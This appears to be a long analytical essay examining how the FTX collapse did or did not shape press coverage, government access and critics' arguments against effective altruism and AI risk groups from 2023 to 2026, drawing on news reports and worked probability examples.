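| Lazzaro, Fortune | 17 October | Open Philanthropy | No | No | None |
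| Matsakis, Semafor | October | Not checked | EA | Yes | Explains the setting of Colson's distancing |

### Did FTX colour the first reports?

None of the four first-day reports in the table, by Kahn, the New York Times, Reuters and Roose, mentions FTX. This is weak evidence about first reports in general. If half of all first-day reports had mentioned FTX, four chosen at random would all omit it one time in 16. If a quarter had, all four would omit it about one time in three. So even a random sample of this size could rule out that most first reports mentioned FTX, but not that a substantial minority did. The evidence is a little stronger than four reports would suggest, because many outlets republish news agency reports like the one from Reuters.

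The scandal could also have affected reporters without appearing in their articles. A journalist might have become more suspicious of rich men with theories about the future, and so quoted more critics or asked harder questions. The first reports were sceptical in places, but their objections concerned hype, existing harms, weak enforcement and Musk. Critics in AI ethics had held most of these views before FTX failed, so the scepticism can be explained without the scandal.

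Kahn's omission of FTX in March is stronger evidence than an omission by a reporter who might not have known about the connection. The same is true of the New York Times, though it employs many reporters, and those who wrote its March article may not have had the December one in mind.

### Did FTX come up mainly with money and influence?

The table gives little sign that reporters brought up FTX when they asked who was behind the warnings. Four of the articles name a funder, and of those only Vice's also mentions Bankman-Fried, to explain a belief. Its explanation of the money was about Musk.

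Mentions of FTX are more closely tied to explanations of the movement's ideas. Of the six articles that name EA or longtermism, three mention Bankman-Fried, and none of the other four does. This is partly to be expected, because a writer who hasn't mentioned the movement has little reason to mention its disgraced donor. But it still matters for how the scandal could have hurt AI risk groups. An article that presented the warning as the product of a philosophy might remind readers of FTX, while one that presented it as the view of famous scientists would not. Groups that dropped the EA label may therefore have made articles less likely to mention them alongside Bankman-Fried, whatever the label did to opinions of them.

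Reporters' questions about money did not lead to FTX in the spring because the pause letter's publisher had a declared funder who was famous and controversial. CAIS, which published the extinction statement, had taken FTX's money, but reporters were more interested in the statement's signatories. The statement was five months old by the time the FTX estate's demand drew attention to CAIS's accounts.

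Journalists also mentioned FTX without referring to effective altruism. New Lines Magazine's *AI hype and panic are two sides of the same coin*, an essay on exaggerated claims about AI, compared Bankman-Fried to Elizabeth Holmes, whose company Theranos won over investors with false claims about blood tests. It used them as examples of technology entrepreneurs whose promises turned into crimes. The comparison might make a reader more wary of OpenAI or Musk, but it doesn't depend on Bankman-Fried's ties to effective altruism. Counting every mention of FTX as a mark against the movement would therefore misclassify such articles.

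### What a proper count would need

A content analysis would use a news database rather than a search engine and include every article on the warnings, whether or not it mentioned FTX. Researchers would first write the coding rules, such as how to tell a first report from a commentary. Two people would then code each article independently to check that they agreed.

The number of articles needed is manageable. Suppose FTX appears in 5% of articles that only describe a warning and in 20% of those that discuss the movement or its donors. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need

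(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 − 0.05)² ≈ 72

articles of each kind. The pause letter alone received enough coverage to supply the descriptive ones. Detailed articles about the movement and its donors would be harder to find in such numbers for the spring of 2023.

The sample has nothing from November 2023, which would be the most revealing month to count. The jury convicted Bankman-Fried a few hours after the Bletchley Park summit closed, so editors had to fit both stories into the next day's news. If reporters thought of FTX as part of the background to fears about AI, the summit coverage of 2 and 3 November should mention it. The count would have to stop before 17 November, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and gave journalists a different reason to write about effective altruism.

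## Did FTX cost AI risk groups standing with officials?

People from groups linked to effective altruism (EA) kept advising governments in 2023, although officials had more reason than the public to hold FTX against these groups, because many American politicians had taken Bankman-Fried's money. The officials who later objected to EA gave other reasons. The exception was a British inquiry into a charity's finances, which did not concern AI.

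The table lists official actions and press investigations that concerned EA's influence or finances.

| Case | Date | Main objection or concern | Part FTX played |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charity Commission inquiry into Effective Ventures | December 2022 | The charity's exposure to FTX, a major funder | The reason for the inquiry |
| Politico Europe on Britain's AI plans | September 2023 | Influence of people focused on AI catastrophe | Incidental at most |
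| Politico on AI fellows in Congress | October 2023 | Conflict of interest through Open Philanthropy's money | Seems to have served only to identify EA |
| The Citizens, a campaigning group, on Britain's AI taskforce | October 2023 | Members' ties to AI companies and EA funders | Part of the criticism |
| House science committee letter on research grants | December 2023 | Quality of AI safety research, openness of awards | None given |
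| Dispute over a US AI Safety Institute appointee | March 2024 | His ties to EA and longtermism | None given by the objectors |
| US defence secretary's action against Anthropic | February 2026 | Limits on military use of its models | None given |
| White House memo attacking EA | Autumn 2026 | EA's priorities | None reported |

These are the reasons people gave. An official who stopped answering an AI risk group's emails because of FTX probably would not have said so publicly, so the public record understates any reluctance officials kept private.

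### Bankman-Fried's political money

Bankman-Fried gave about $40 million to candidates and campaign groups before the US midterm elections of November 2022, making him one of the country's largest political donors. Most of his recorded donations went to Democrats. Ryan Salame, another FTX executive, gave more than $20 million, mostly to Republicans. Prosecutors later alleged that Bankman-Fried had spent over $100 million of customers' deposits on politics, partly through straw donors, who give someone else's money under their own names. Salame and Nishad Singh pleaded guilty to campaign finance offences in 2023.

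Some of this money promoted pandemic prevention, a cause that effective altruists cared about. Protect Our Future, a campaign committee that Bankman-Fried financed, said it supported candidates who would work to prevent pandemics. In the spring of 2022 it spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist running in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Oregon. Flynn, who had worked on AI and pandemic policy, lost by a wide margin. Bankman-Fried's brother Gabe ran Guarding Against Pandemics, which lobbied Congress to spend billions of dollars on preparedness.

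After the bankruptcy, some politicians gave charities a sum equal to their FTX-linked donations. In February 2023 the FTX estate asked recipients to return the money by the end of the month and warned that giving it to charity would not protect them from a lawsuit. The Democratic Party's national committee and its two congressional campaign committees set aside a combined total of more than $1 million. The estate pursued some lawsuits over political donations until 2025.

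So when the pause letter appeared in March 2023, many people in Congress had recently dealt with FTX as a practical problem. This could have hurt AI risk groups in two ways. Politicians embarrassed by a donation might have avoided anyone connected with the donor. Or staff who had watched a rich technologist fund a campaign about a rare catastrophe might have been suspicious of another group, also funded by technology fortunes, that came to talk about human extinction. That suspicion could have harmed groups that had never received anything from FTX.

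A politician could return Bankman-Fried's donation without ever learning about effective altruism, since most of the news was about cryptocurrency and stolen deposits. FTX money had also gone to both parties, so a politician who attacked an AI group for taking it risked awkward questions about his own FTX money. This may be one reason the scandal was of little use for attacking AI groups in Washington.

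### Were policy staff "unusually spooked"?

The most direct claim that the scandal had a special effect in policy circles is secondhand. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* relays a report that people working in policy were "unusually spooked", but does not say who made the report, how many people were worried or where they worked. Its survey results did not cover officials, so they could not test the claim.

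It is also unclear whose fear the claim describes. If officials were spooked, AI risk groups should have received fewer invitations and had more trouble placing people in government. If effective altruists with policy jobs were spooked, they might have hidden their ties to the movement while officials treated them as before. Daniel Colson tried to distance himself from EA while meeting two dozen lawmakers, which looks more like the second case. One author doubted that outsiders cared as much as effective altruists in policy believed. That also fits the second case, since people inside a movement are likely to exaggerate how closely others follow its scandals.

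No one seems to have published a 2023 survey of congressional staff on what they knew about EA and whether it affected whom they met. Such a survey could have shown whether FTX cost AI risk groups standing with officials.

### Hearings, forums and the executive order

Congress kept inviting people with ties to the movement or its funders. The House Science Committee (2023) called Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, as a witness on 22 June, two months after Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI. On 25 July a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had signed both of the year's main warnings. The FTX estate was still a large shareholder in Amodei's company, Anthropic, when he testified.

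That autumn, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held nine closed "AI Insight Forums", at which senators questioned invited experts and executives. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute took part in October. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took part in December, in a session partly about "doomsday scenarios". Both institutes were among the groups most closely associated with extinction warnings, and this was about a year after the collapse. Schumer's office had chosen the subject as well as the guests.

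The Biden administration was receptive too. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about them and share the results of safety tests. At an internal RAND meeting that month, Matheny claimed that RAND's analyses had helped to shape new export controls and an important step that the White House was due to take the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Given the timing, he almost certainly meant the executive order, though as RAND's head he had an interest in exaggerating its influence.

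Open Philanthropy had connections in Washington before the Future Fund existed. Between 2019 and 2021 it gave $97 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that Matheny founded, and was almost its only funder. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that Georgetown kept paying Ben Buchanan, the director of a CSET project, after he joined the government, which reimbursed the university each month. Buchanan later became Biden's special adviser on AI. The Future Fund lasted less than nine months and mostly made small AI grants, so its end removed little of the network through which people worried about AI reached officials.

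Access on this scale makes it unlikely that officials were generally reluctant to deal with EA-linked experts, but it doesn't rule out an effect from FTX. Politicians' interest in AI rose so quickly after ChatGPT that these groups could have gained access overall while losing some invitations because of the scandal. Most of the people invited also had credentials of their own, as company heads, famous scientists or the president of a long-established research institute. Officials would have found it easier to turn away young campaigners without such positions, and nobody has counted how often that happened.

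### Politico's investigation of congressional fellows

Politico's October 2023 investigation was the most prominent attack that year on the movement's influence in Washington. It reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The dispute was mostly about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical knowledge and places them in policy jobs for one or two years.

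According to Lazzaro's summary of the findings, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators leading Schumer's work on AI, each had an Open Philanthropy-funded fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose plans included licences for advanced AI. His fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. This was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay for staff in Congress and the executive branch.

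Critics objected that Open Philanthropy had ties to the companies Congress was trying to regulate. It had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran it, had joined OpenAI's board. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Licences for advanced models might protect companies like these from smaller competitors. Critics also feared that Open Philanthropy's network was drawing lawmakers' attention to long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict technology companies immediately.

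Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, answered that rules for the most powerful models would impose costs specifically on companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The rules would exempt start-ups and independent researchers building less dangerous systems, he said, which would help them compete. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the Biden White House's principles for AI, disagreed, saying that any limits on who could work on risky AI would favour the leading companies. Both effects are possible, because a rule can be expensive for OpenAI and still discourage a start-up from building a competing model.

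Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied most fully in a 2023 interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* He said that Open Philanthropy had incubated the fellowship because he had no registered nonprofit, but that he had run it independently from the start. He also said that fellows and their host offices chose what to work on, and that Horizon took no policy positions and refused money from donors who wanted to influence particular policies. He added that some former employees of AI companies were quite critical of those companies.

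This answers the suggestion that Open Philanthropy gave the fellows orders, but a funder can also influence Congress by deciding which kinds of expertise to pay for. That influence is a greater concern because Horizon depends on one donor. The Washington Examiner reports that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Other foundations also contributed, and Zwetsloot described Open Philanthropy as one of several intended funders.

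Some evidence suggests that the fellows did not share one view. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that the fellows' opinions on EA varied widely, and some had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI. Nobody appears to have compared the fellows' advice with that of other staff, which would be a better test of the charge.

FTX played little part in the criticism of Horizon. Politico seems to have mentioned Bankman-Fried only in a clause identifying effective altruism for readers, and Lazzaro's summary left him out. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's interviewer asked Zwetsloot about Open Philanthropy, the neglect of current harms and the "revolving door" between AI companies and government, but not about FTX. The omission is understandable, because Open Philanthropy's money was enough to support the accusation that rich effective altruists were buying political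 influence. Bankman-Fried would have been another example, but he had no known role in the fellowship.

Horizon's programme continued after the investigation. By 2025 it had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, as well as others in the White House and the departments of Defense and Commerce. While Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, was hosting a fellow, his office wrote letters raising concerns about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China, and that August he introduced a bill giving American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. The Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill and got no reply. Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at a watchdog group, still called such placements a conflict of interest, as he had in 2023, and was worried about the same funders.

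### Britain's taskforce and the Bletchley summit

FTX had little presence in British politics, so ministers had fewer donations that could embarrass them. The collapse did lead the Charity Commission, which oversees charities in England and Wales, to open an inquiry in December 2022 into the British arm of Effective Ventures. FTX's foundation had been a major funder of the charity. The inquiry covered the charity's assets and governance, not what effective altruists were telling the government about AI.

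British ministers took the extinction warning seriously within days. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak responded publicly to the Center for AI Safety's statement, saying the government was looking at the issue "very carefully", and in June he announced an international summit. On 26 October 2023, the day after the FTX estate asked a court for the center's payment records, he quoted the statement in a speech about AI.

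The government had also created the Frontier AI Taskforce to study the most capable models. Its expert advisers included Bengio and Paul Christiano, an effective altruist who had founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In September 2023 the taskforce named the Center for AI Safety and ARC's evaluation team among its first partners. Both the center and ARC had received FTX grants, and the FTX estate was questioning one of them at the time.

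That month Politico Europe reported that people preoccupied with AI catastrophe, several of them linked to EA, were shaping Sunak's policy. The main complaint was that the government was focusing on hypothetical disasters and neglecting existing harms. Any mention of FTX was incidental to this complaint.

The Citizens made more use of the scandal in an investigation published by Byline Times two days before the summit. *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) said that EA had faced serious criticism, "particularly in light of the collapse" of FTX. It reported that Christiano sat on the board of Ought, a research nonprofit that had received $5 million from FTX's fund in 2022, and quoted a writer who thought anyone who had taken Bankman-Fried's money should feel compelled to return it. It also noted that leaders of the movement had dismissed warnings about him.

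FTX was only part of the article's criticism, much of which concerned other money and personal ties. Matt Clifford, who was helping to organise the summit, had co-founded an investment company backed by the founders of DeepMind. David Krueger, one of the taskforce's two expert researchers, had received about $2.3 million from EA funders. Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy, and was living with Karnofsky, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, where Christiano worked.

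The article's FTX passage is weaker evidence of a conflict of interest than the rest of the article. Ought's FTX grant might have raised the question of whether Ought should repay creditors, but by October 2023 FTX could not reward or punish Christiano for anything he told the British government. Open Philanthropy could, at least in principle, because it was still making grants. The article also left out that ARC had promised soon after the bankruptcy to return its own FTX grant, which counts in Christiano's favour.

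The department responsible for the taskforce did not answer The Citizens' questions. The taskforce had said that appointments would follow the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy. The summit went ahead two days later, and the government's list of participants included the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, ARC, RAND and Open Philanthropy. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, a permanent body. British officials could easily have read an article that raised FTX as a concern about one of their advisers, but they made no visible change.

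### The House committee's letter

The first formal objection from American lawmakers came after the executive order. The US AI Safety Institute, a new part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was going to pay outside organisations for research. On 14 December 2023 six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director to ask how NIST would choose these organisations. The signatories included the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren.

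House Science Committee leaders criticised the whole field of AI safety. They wrote that its findings were "often self-referential" and lacked the improvement that comes from outside experts' criticism, and that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) lists the outcomes they wanted to avoid, including invalid evaluation methods and research hidden by corporate secrecy. They argued that designing good tests for successive language models could take years and that NIST should not sacrifice quality for speed, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023).

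Neither account of the letter mentions FTX, effective altruism or RAND. Politico made the connection to RAND, reporting that the members complained because NIST had not announced a competition for a possible grant to the think tank. In March 2024, the technology news site VentureBeat repeated this and quoted a description of RAND as tied to technology billionaires and effective altruism.

The letter damaged the field's standing with one committee, but the evidence suggests that the causes were scientific quality and the way NIST was awarding money. Concern about unreviewed research would have been reasonable even if FTX had never existed, and the members' remedy was to hold safety researchers to the same standards as other recipients of federal money. "Self-referential" can plausibly be read as a criticism of EA, whose researchers often published on their own forums and cited one another,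 and the members may have meant it that way.

### Paul Christiano and the US AI Safety Institute

Three months later, an appointment at the same institute caused a dispute openly about effective altruism. VentureBeat reported in March 2024 that NIST staff had threatened to resign over the expected hiring of Christiano, which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had allegedly ordered to be rushed through. The staff feared that his association with EA and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity.

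The report relied on at least two anonymous sources and didn't give the number of people who had threatened to leave. Members of the EA Forum noticed that it also didn't specify whether the sources worked at NIST, though one member thought the claim was probably broadly correct. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano as "extremely qualified" for some of the tasks in the executive order, including those on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. He also sympathised with the NIST scientists, whose institute was used to careful measurement and now had to evaluate hypothetical risks.

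VentureBeat mentioned FTX in a parenthesis, describing EA as a movement "made famous by FTX founder and jailbird Sam Bankman-Fried". In its account, the objectors did not bring him up. They could easily have linked Christiano to FTX, since he had founded one nonprofit that took money from FTX and sat on the board of another. Byline Times had published part of this five months earlier. Either the objectors did not know or they thought Christiano's beliefs were the more serious problem.

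Raimondo appointed Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the institute in April 2024. She had an obvious reason to choose him, since he had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI and helped develop the technique of training them on human feedback. The dispute over his appointment shows that by 2024 a link with EA could lose someone goodwill inside an agency, though he still got the job. However, the dispute came after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, which many people also blamed on EA.

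### The Trump administration and effective altruism

EA became a much greater liability in Washington after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. His AI adviser, David Sacks, accused the movement's funders of financing exaggerated fears, a charge that Fortune (2025) traced to Open Philanthropy's grants. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, the administration's first major action against an AI company in which an official cited EA.

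Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" while trying to control how the armed forces used its models. He demanded access for every lawful purpose in his statement, which the EA Forum post *Department of War* reproduced. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) described months of negotiations before the announcement. The company had wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

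In this contract dispute, Hegseth blamed effective altruism for what he saw as Anthropic's unreasonable position. He did not cite FTX as a reason, although it had once been one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Anthropic would presumably have faced the same demand even if its founders had no ties to effective altruism, because the military wanted the models without the company's restrictions.

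In September 2026 the criticism broadened from one company to the movement. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that leading voices in the administration had made EA a target that week. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that EA was accused of promoting AI "doom", and that critics saw the attacks as a distraction from growing public concern about AI. The AFP report *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026) said a White House memo accused the movement of wanting to save "shrimp over families", a reference to its animal welfare work.

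AFP's report mentions FTX only as part of the movement's history, describing steady growth until 2022, serious damage from the collapse, and a recovery under way by 2026. In the accusations it relays, the administration says the movement exaggerates AI's dangers, seeks tougher regulation and cares about the wrong things. FTX may have made "effective altruism" a more useful insult by giving the name a bad reputation among people who had barely heard of it. But although officials in 2026 had a strong incentive to discredit warnings about AI, the accusations they are known to have made did not rely on the fraud.

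## What were critics arguing when they mentioned FTX?

Critics of AI risk groups who mentioned FTX mostly did so to identify effective altruism (EA) for readers, or to add an example to a complaint they could have made without it. Some critics did rely on the scandal, arguing either that the same way of reasoning had produced both the fraud and the warnings about AI, or that people who had trusted Bankman-Fried did not deserve to be trusted about AI.

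One way to tell whether a critic used FTX as an argument or as a label is to remove FTX and Bankman-Fried from the text and check whether the conclusion still follows. This shows only how much the critic's argument depended on FTX. The conclusion may be false even if it still follows, and an argument that depends on FTX may be reasonable, because the fraud can be evidence.

| Use of FTX | Premises | Conclusion | Without FTX |
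| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tag | Bankman-Fried supported EA, and readers have heard of him | None stated | Nothing changes |
| Association | Bankman-Fried was a fraudster with ties to EA and Anthropic | Their warnings are suspect | No support remains |
| Shared reasoning | EA lets large expected benefits excuse present harm; this led to the fraud; the case for AI safety relies on it too | AI safety may excuse harm as well | Follows from other premises, with less evidence |
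| Poor judgement | EA leaders misjudged Bankman-Fried; they also judge AI risk | Their view of AI risk deserves less trust | No support remains |
| Donor control | Research follows funding; a few rich believers supply it | Their beliefs set the agenda | Still follows |

### FTX as a tag

Politico's 2023 investigation of congressional fellows described EA in a typical way, as a movement "made famous by disgraced FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried", in a passage reproduced in Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies*. A reporter can defend this description as helpful to readers, since about a fifth of American adults had heard of Bankman-Fried and hardly any could describe EA.

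Naming Moskovitz would have been more informative, since Politico was writing about his money. The word "disgraced" also encourages readers to think less of the movement without giving a reason that a defender could answer. Cutting the clause about FTX would not have weakened the article's case about conflicts of interest.

Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, also used the scandal to introduce another subject in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), published 19 days after the bankruptcy. She began by observing that EA was under scrutiny because of Bankman-Fried, but that people had written less about its influence on AI research. FTX made the essay timely, but her argument, which came later, was about money.

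### Guilt by association

On 1 March 2026 Elon Musk endorsed a claim by Lukas, a technology commentator, that Anthropic had "FTX energy". Lukas compared the two companies' roots in EA, their "genius nerd" founders and their habit of marketing themselves as the responsible ones. U.Today's *Musk Believes Anthropic Has SBF Vibes* (2026) added that Bankman-Fried had put $500 million stolen from customers into Anthropic. Strom (2026) also linked him to the company in a headline on the conservative site HotAir, *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*.

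Bankman-Fried's use of stolen money to buy Anthropic shares gives no reason to think that Anthropic knew where the money came from, or that it is wrong about AI. Musk called longtermism a close match for his own philosophy in 2022, and MacAskill reportedly put him in touch with Bankman-Fried, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*. If such ties discredited a person's views on AI, they would also discredit those of Musk, who owns a company that competes with Anthropic.

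Lukas's point about marketing is better than the comparison around it. Bankman-Fried's reputation for generosity made people less careful with him. Any company can easily present itself as responsible, so outsiders should ask for audits and enforceable commitments instead of relying on its founders' good intentions. This advice is sensible, but Theranos would illustrate it equally well. It also gives no reason to single out Anthropic, because it also applies to OpenAI and Musk's company.

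### Did the same reasoning produce the fraud and the warnings?

Some of the first people to ask whether EA had encouraged the fraud were inside the movement. Moskovitz, its largest remaining donor, wrote that EA had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's conduct or given him a convenient rationalisation, and that "Either is bad" (Fortune, 2022). The Vox journalist Sigal Samuel speculated that Bankman-Fried might have thought his planned giving would do enough good to justify risking customers' money, according to an essay republished by Common Dreams (2022).

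An invented example shows how such reasoning could work. A trader holds $1 billion of customers' deposits and can place a bet with a 60% chance of tripling the money and a 40% chance of losing it all. If he wins, he returns the deposits and gives $2 billion to charity. The expected gain to charity and the expected loss to customers are

0.6 × $2 billion = $1.2 billion and 0.4 × $1 billion = $0.4 billion.

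Someone who only adds up totals sees a net gain of $0.8 billion and places the bet. The longtermist case for AI grants has a similar structure, in which a tiny chance of preventing extinction outweighs the near-certain good that bed nets would do. In both cases, a large enough possible gain can excuse a loss in the present.

A donor who funds AI research instead of bed nets gambles with his own money, while the trader gambles with deposits that customers never agreed to risk. A person can therefore consistently accept the calculation for grants and reject it for deposits, as long as they also accept a rule against taking other people's property.

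### MacAskill's defence

As FTX collapsed, MacAskill wrote on Twitter that anyone who had deceived customers had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community", as Blockworks' *Ineffective Altruist* reported. He said the movement had emphasised honesty and common-sense moral limits for years, and that a clear-thinking effective altruist should strongly oppose the idea that ends justify means. Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thought that "no plausible ethics" permitted someone who had lost money trading to take other people's money for riskier bets. The Centre for Effective Altruism also said that EA required integrity, in a statement that Truthdig's *The Grift Brothers* quotes while attacking this defence.

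Some doubters accepted MacAskill's account of what the movement taught. *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity*, a New Yorker article, agreed that nothing in EA's main texts recommends pursuing a good end by any means. But it reported that members worried that their shared philosophy could have led to the deceit. On one reading of what Bankman-Fried told Vox, he was so committed to the greatest good that he ignored ordinary ethical rules. The Prindle Institute's *FTX, Effective Altruism, and Ends Justifying Means* questioned MacAskill's blanket rejection of the idea that ends justify means.

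Peter Singer, whose philosophy helped to inspire the movement, made the defence harder to sustain by writing that effective altruists were right that the end sometimes justifies the means (Singer, 2022). This doesn't excuse the fraud, because a careful utilitarian would count the damage that exposure does to customers' trust and to the causes themselves. In the trader's case, the expected gain would disappear if failure also cost those causes more than $2 billion in future donations, because 0.4 × $2 billion = $0.8 billion. But the rule against theft would then depend on such estimates, and a confident trader might decide that nobody would catch him.

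A Washington Post column from October 2023, quoted by a reader in the comments on Naked Capitalism, asked whether effective altruists could be right to do what Bankman-Fried was accused of if they used the proceeds to increase human happiness. The movement's answer seemed to be that cheating is obviously wrong. The columnist thought this answer made EA "something of an intellectual scam", presumably because a movement that promises to calculate the best action was falling back on ordinary morality. But people can coherently try to do as much good as possible within moral limits, as most donors already do. Accepting such limits makes EA less radical, but that is a smaller problem than fraud.

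MacAskill's defence answers the charge that EA told Bankman-Fried to steal, but not Moskovitz's worry about rationalisation, since a person can use a doctrine to excuse something it forbids. MacAskill conceded at the time that he had probably been wrong to think people were unlikely to misuse EA ideas.

It is uncertain whether Bankman-Fried actually reasoned this way. By June 2022 his charitable fund had granted less than 1% of the wealth people believed he had, and critics took such figures as a sign that he mainly wanted a good reputation. But he had said he would give away most of his wealth over 10 to 20 years, so his modest early giving doesn't show whether he was sincere.

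### From the fraud to the AI agenda

Even if EA reasoning helped cause the fraud, a critic still has to show that the AI warnings depend on that reasoning. Molly White, a critic of the cryptocurrency industry, came closest to making both parts of this argument in *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed in late 2023. She argued that turning moral questions into equations lets a person justify almost anything, such as a high-paid job at a weapons company, MacAskill's view that people should not boycott sweatshops or, at the extreme, a massive fraud to fund good causes. She then argued that talk of superintelligent AI distracts people from workers' conditions, biased algorithms and other present harms, which is convenient for those who profit from AI.

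White's claim about moral equations doesn't depend on the FTX fraud, because the examples of jobs and sweatshops also support it. Others had made a similar claim before the collapse, including Émile P. Torres in an October 2021 essay against longtermism. FTX adds a case in which someone close to the movement did enormous harm, but it supports the claim only if EA reasoning contributed to Sam Bankman-Fried's decisions.

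The weakest step is the one from longtermism to the warnings. Nobody needs trillions of future people to worry about extinction. A 1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people now alive would mean

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 expected deaths,

which is reason enough for concern if the 1% is right. A critic can dispute that probability, but the fraud has no bearing on it. The 2023 warnings did not propose harming anyone for a greater good either. The pause letter asked for a six-month delay, and the extinction statement proposed no policy.

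The argument has more force against a donor who uses future populations to justify neglecting people alive today, and some force against anyone who might one day propose drastic measures to prevent extinction. White also applied it to the other side. She thought "effective accelerationism", the view that technology should advance as fast as possible, could justify nearly any action too, because its followers weigh a vast future benefit against every present objection.

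### Misjudging Bankman-Fried and judging AI

TIME reported in March 2023 that EA leaders had heard repeated complaints about Bankman-Fried as early as 2018. A critic could make a serious argument from that report. The movement claims to be unusually good at reasoning about risks that others ignore, yet its leaders supported Bankman-Fried despite warnings from people who had worked with him. Judgements about AI extinction are harder to check than judgements about a colleague, so the public has to rely on the record of the people making them.

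One reply to the critics is that professional investors also missed the fraud, although they had money at stake and could examine the company. But MacAskill and others knew Bankman-Fried personally and had heard complaints that most investors had not.

Invented numbers show why those complaints matter. Suppose that someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that EA's leaders are good judges, and that the fraud would fool 60% of good judges and 90% of poor ones. After learning that it fooled these leaders, the person should lower the 50% to

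0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 40%.

If the complaints were clear enough that Bankman-Fried would have fooled only 30% of good judges, the probability that the leaders had good judgement falls to 25%. The collapse alone is therefore fairly weak evidence of bad judgement, and what the leaders had heard beforehand is stronger evidence.

Effective altruists' trust in Bankman-Fried is evidence about how well they judge people, but the critics' argument holds only if it is also evidence about how well they judge machine learning. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose signatures gave the extinction statement much of its authority, had not vouched for Bankman-Fried. The argument is stronger against the movement's grant-makers, who decide which people and organisations to trust, than against the scientists' assessment of AI.

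In 2018, EA's leaders took a warning about Sam Bankman-Fried too lightly. Because they underestimated a real danger, the episode is not much evidence for the claim by critics of the 2023 AI warnings that the movement exaggerates dangers.

None of the long essays by Gebru, White or the philosopher Alice Crary relies on this argument, which fails without FTX. Fortune (2025) reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, argued in October 2025 that the EA and AI safety lobby was angry about losing influence and credibility. He may have had something like this argument in mind, but EA's opponents could have blamed that loss on several things, including the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman.

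### Rich donors and the research agenda

In her Wired essay, Gebru mainly argued that research priorities follow funding. Billionaires who shared EA's beliefs were paying for work on "beneficial" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, and she thought this led the field to pursue a utopia while its products hurt marginalised people. She listed Bankman-Fried with Musk, Moskovitz, Tallinn, Thiel and others. As evidence of EA's influence, she cited OpenAI, whose GPT-3 model she said had set off a race to build larger language models.

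Two of her examples involved FTX. The Future Fund was sponsoring an AI safety workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, with $100,000 in prizes for the best papers, a sum she had not seen in any academic discipline. She also wrote that most of Anthropic's $704 million came from EA billionaires. Bankman-Fried's $500 million was 71% of that total, so her claim about Anthropic depends on his investment.

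Both examples concern his money, however, and would be just as strong if he had earned it honestly. The conclusion would still hold without him because the other donors remain. It is doubtful that those donors are as responsible for the race as she claims. She connects harmful products from Meta and Stability AI to EA only through the competition that OpenAI started, and companies have ordinary commercial reasons to compete.

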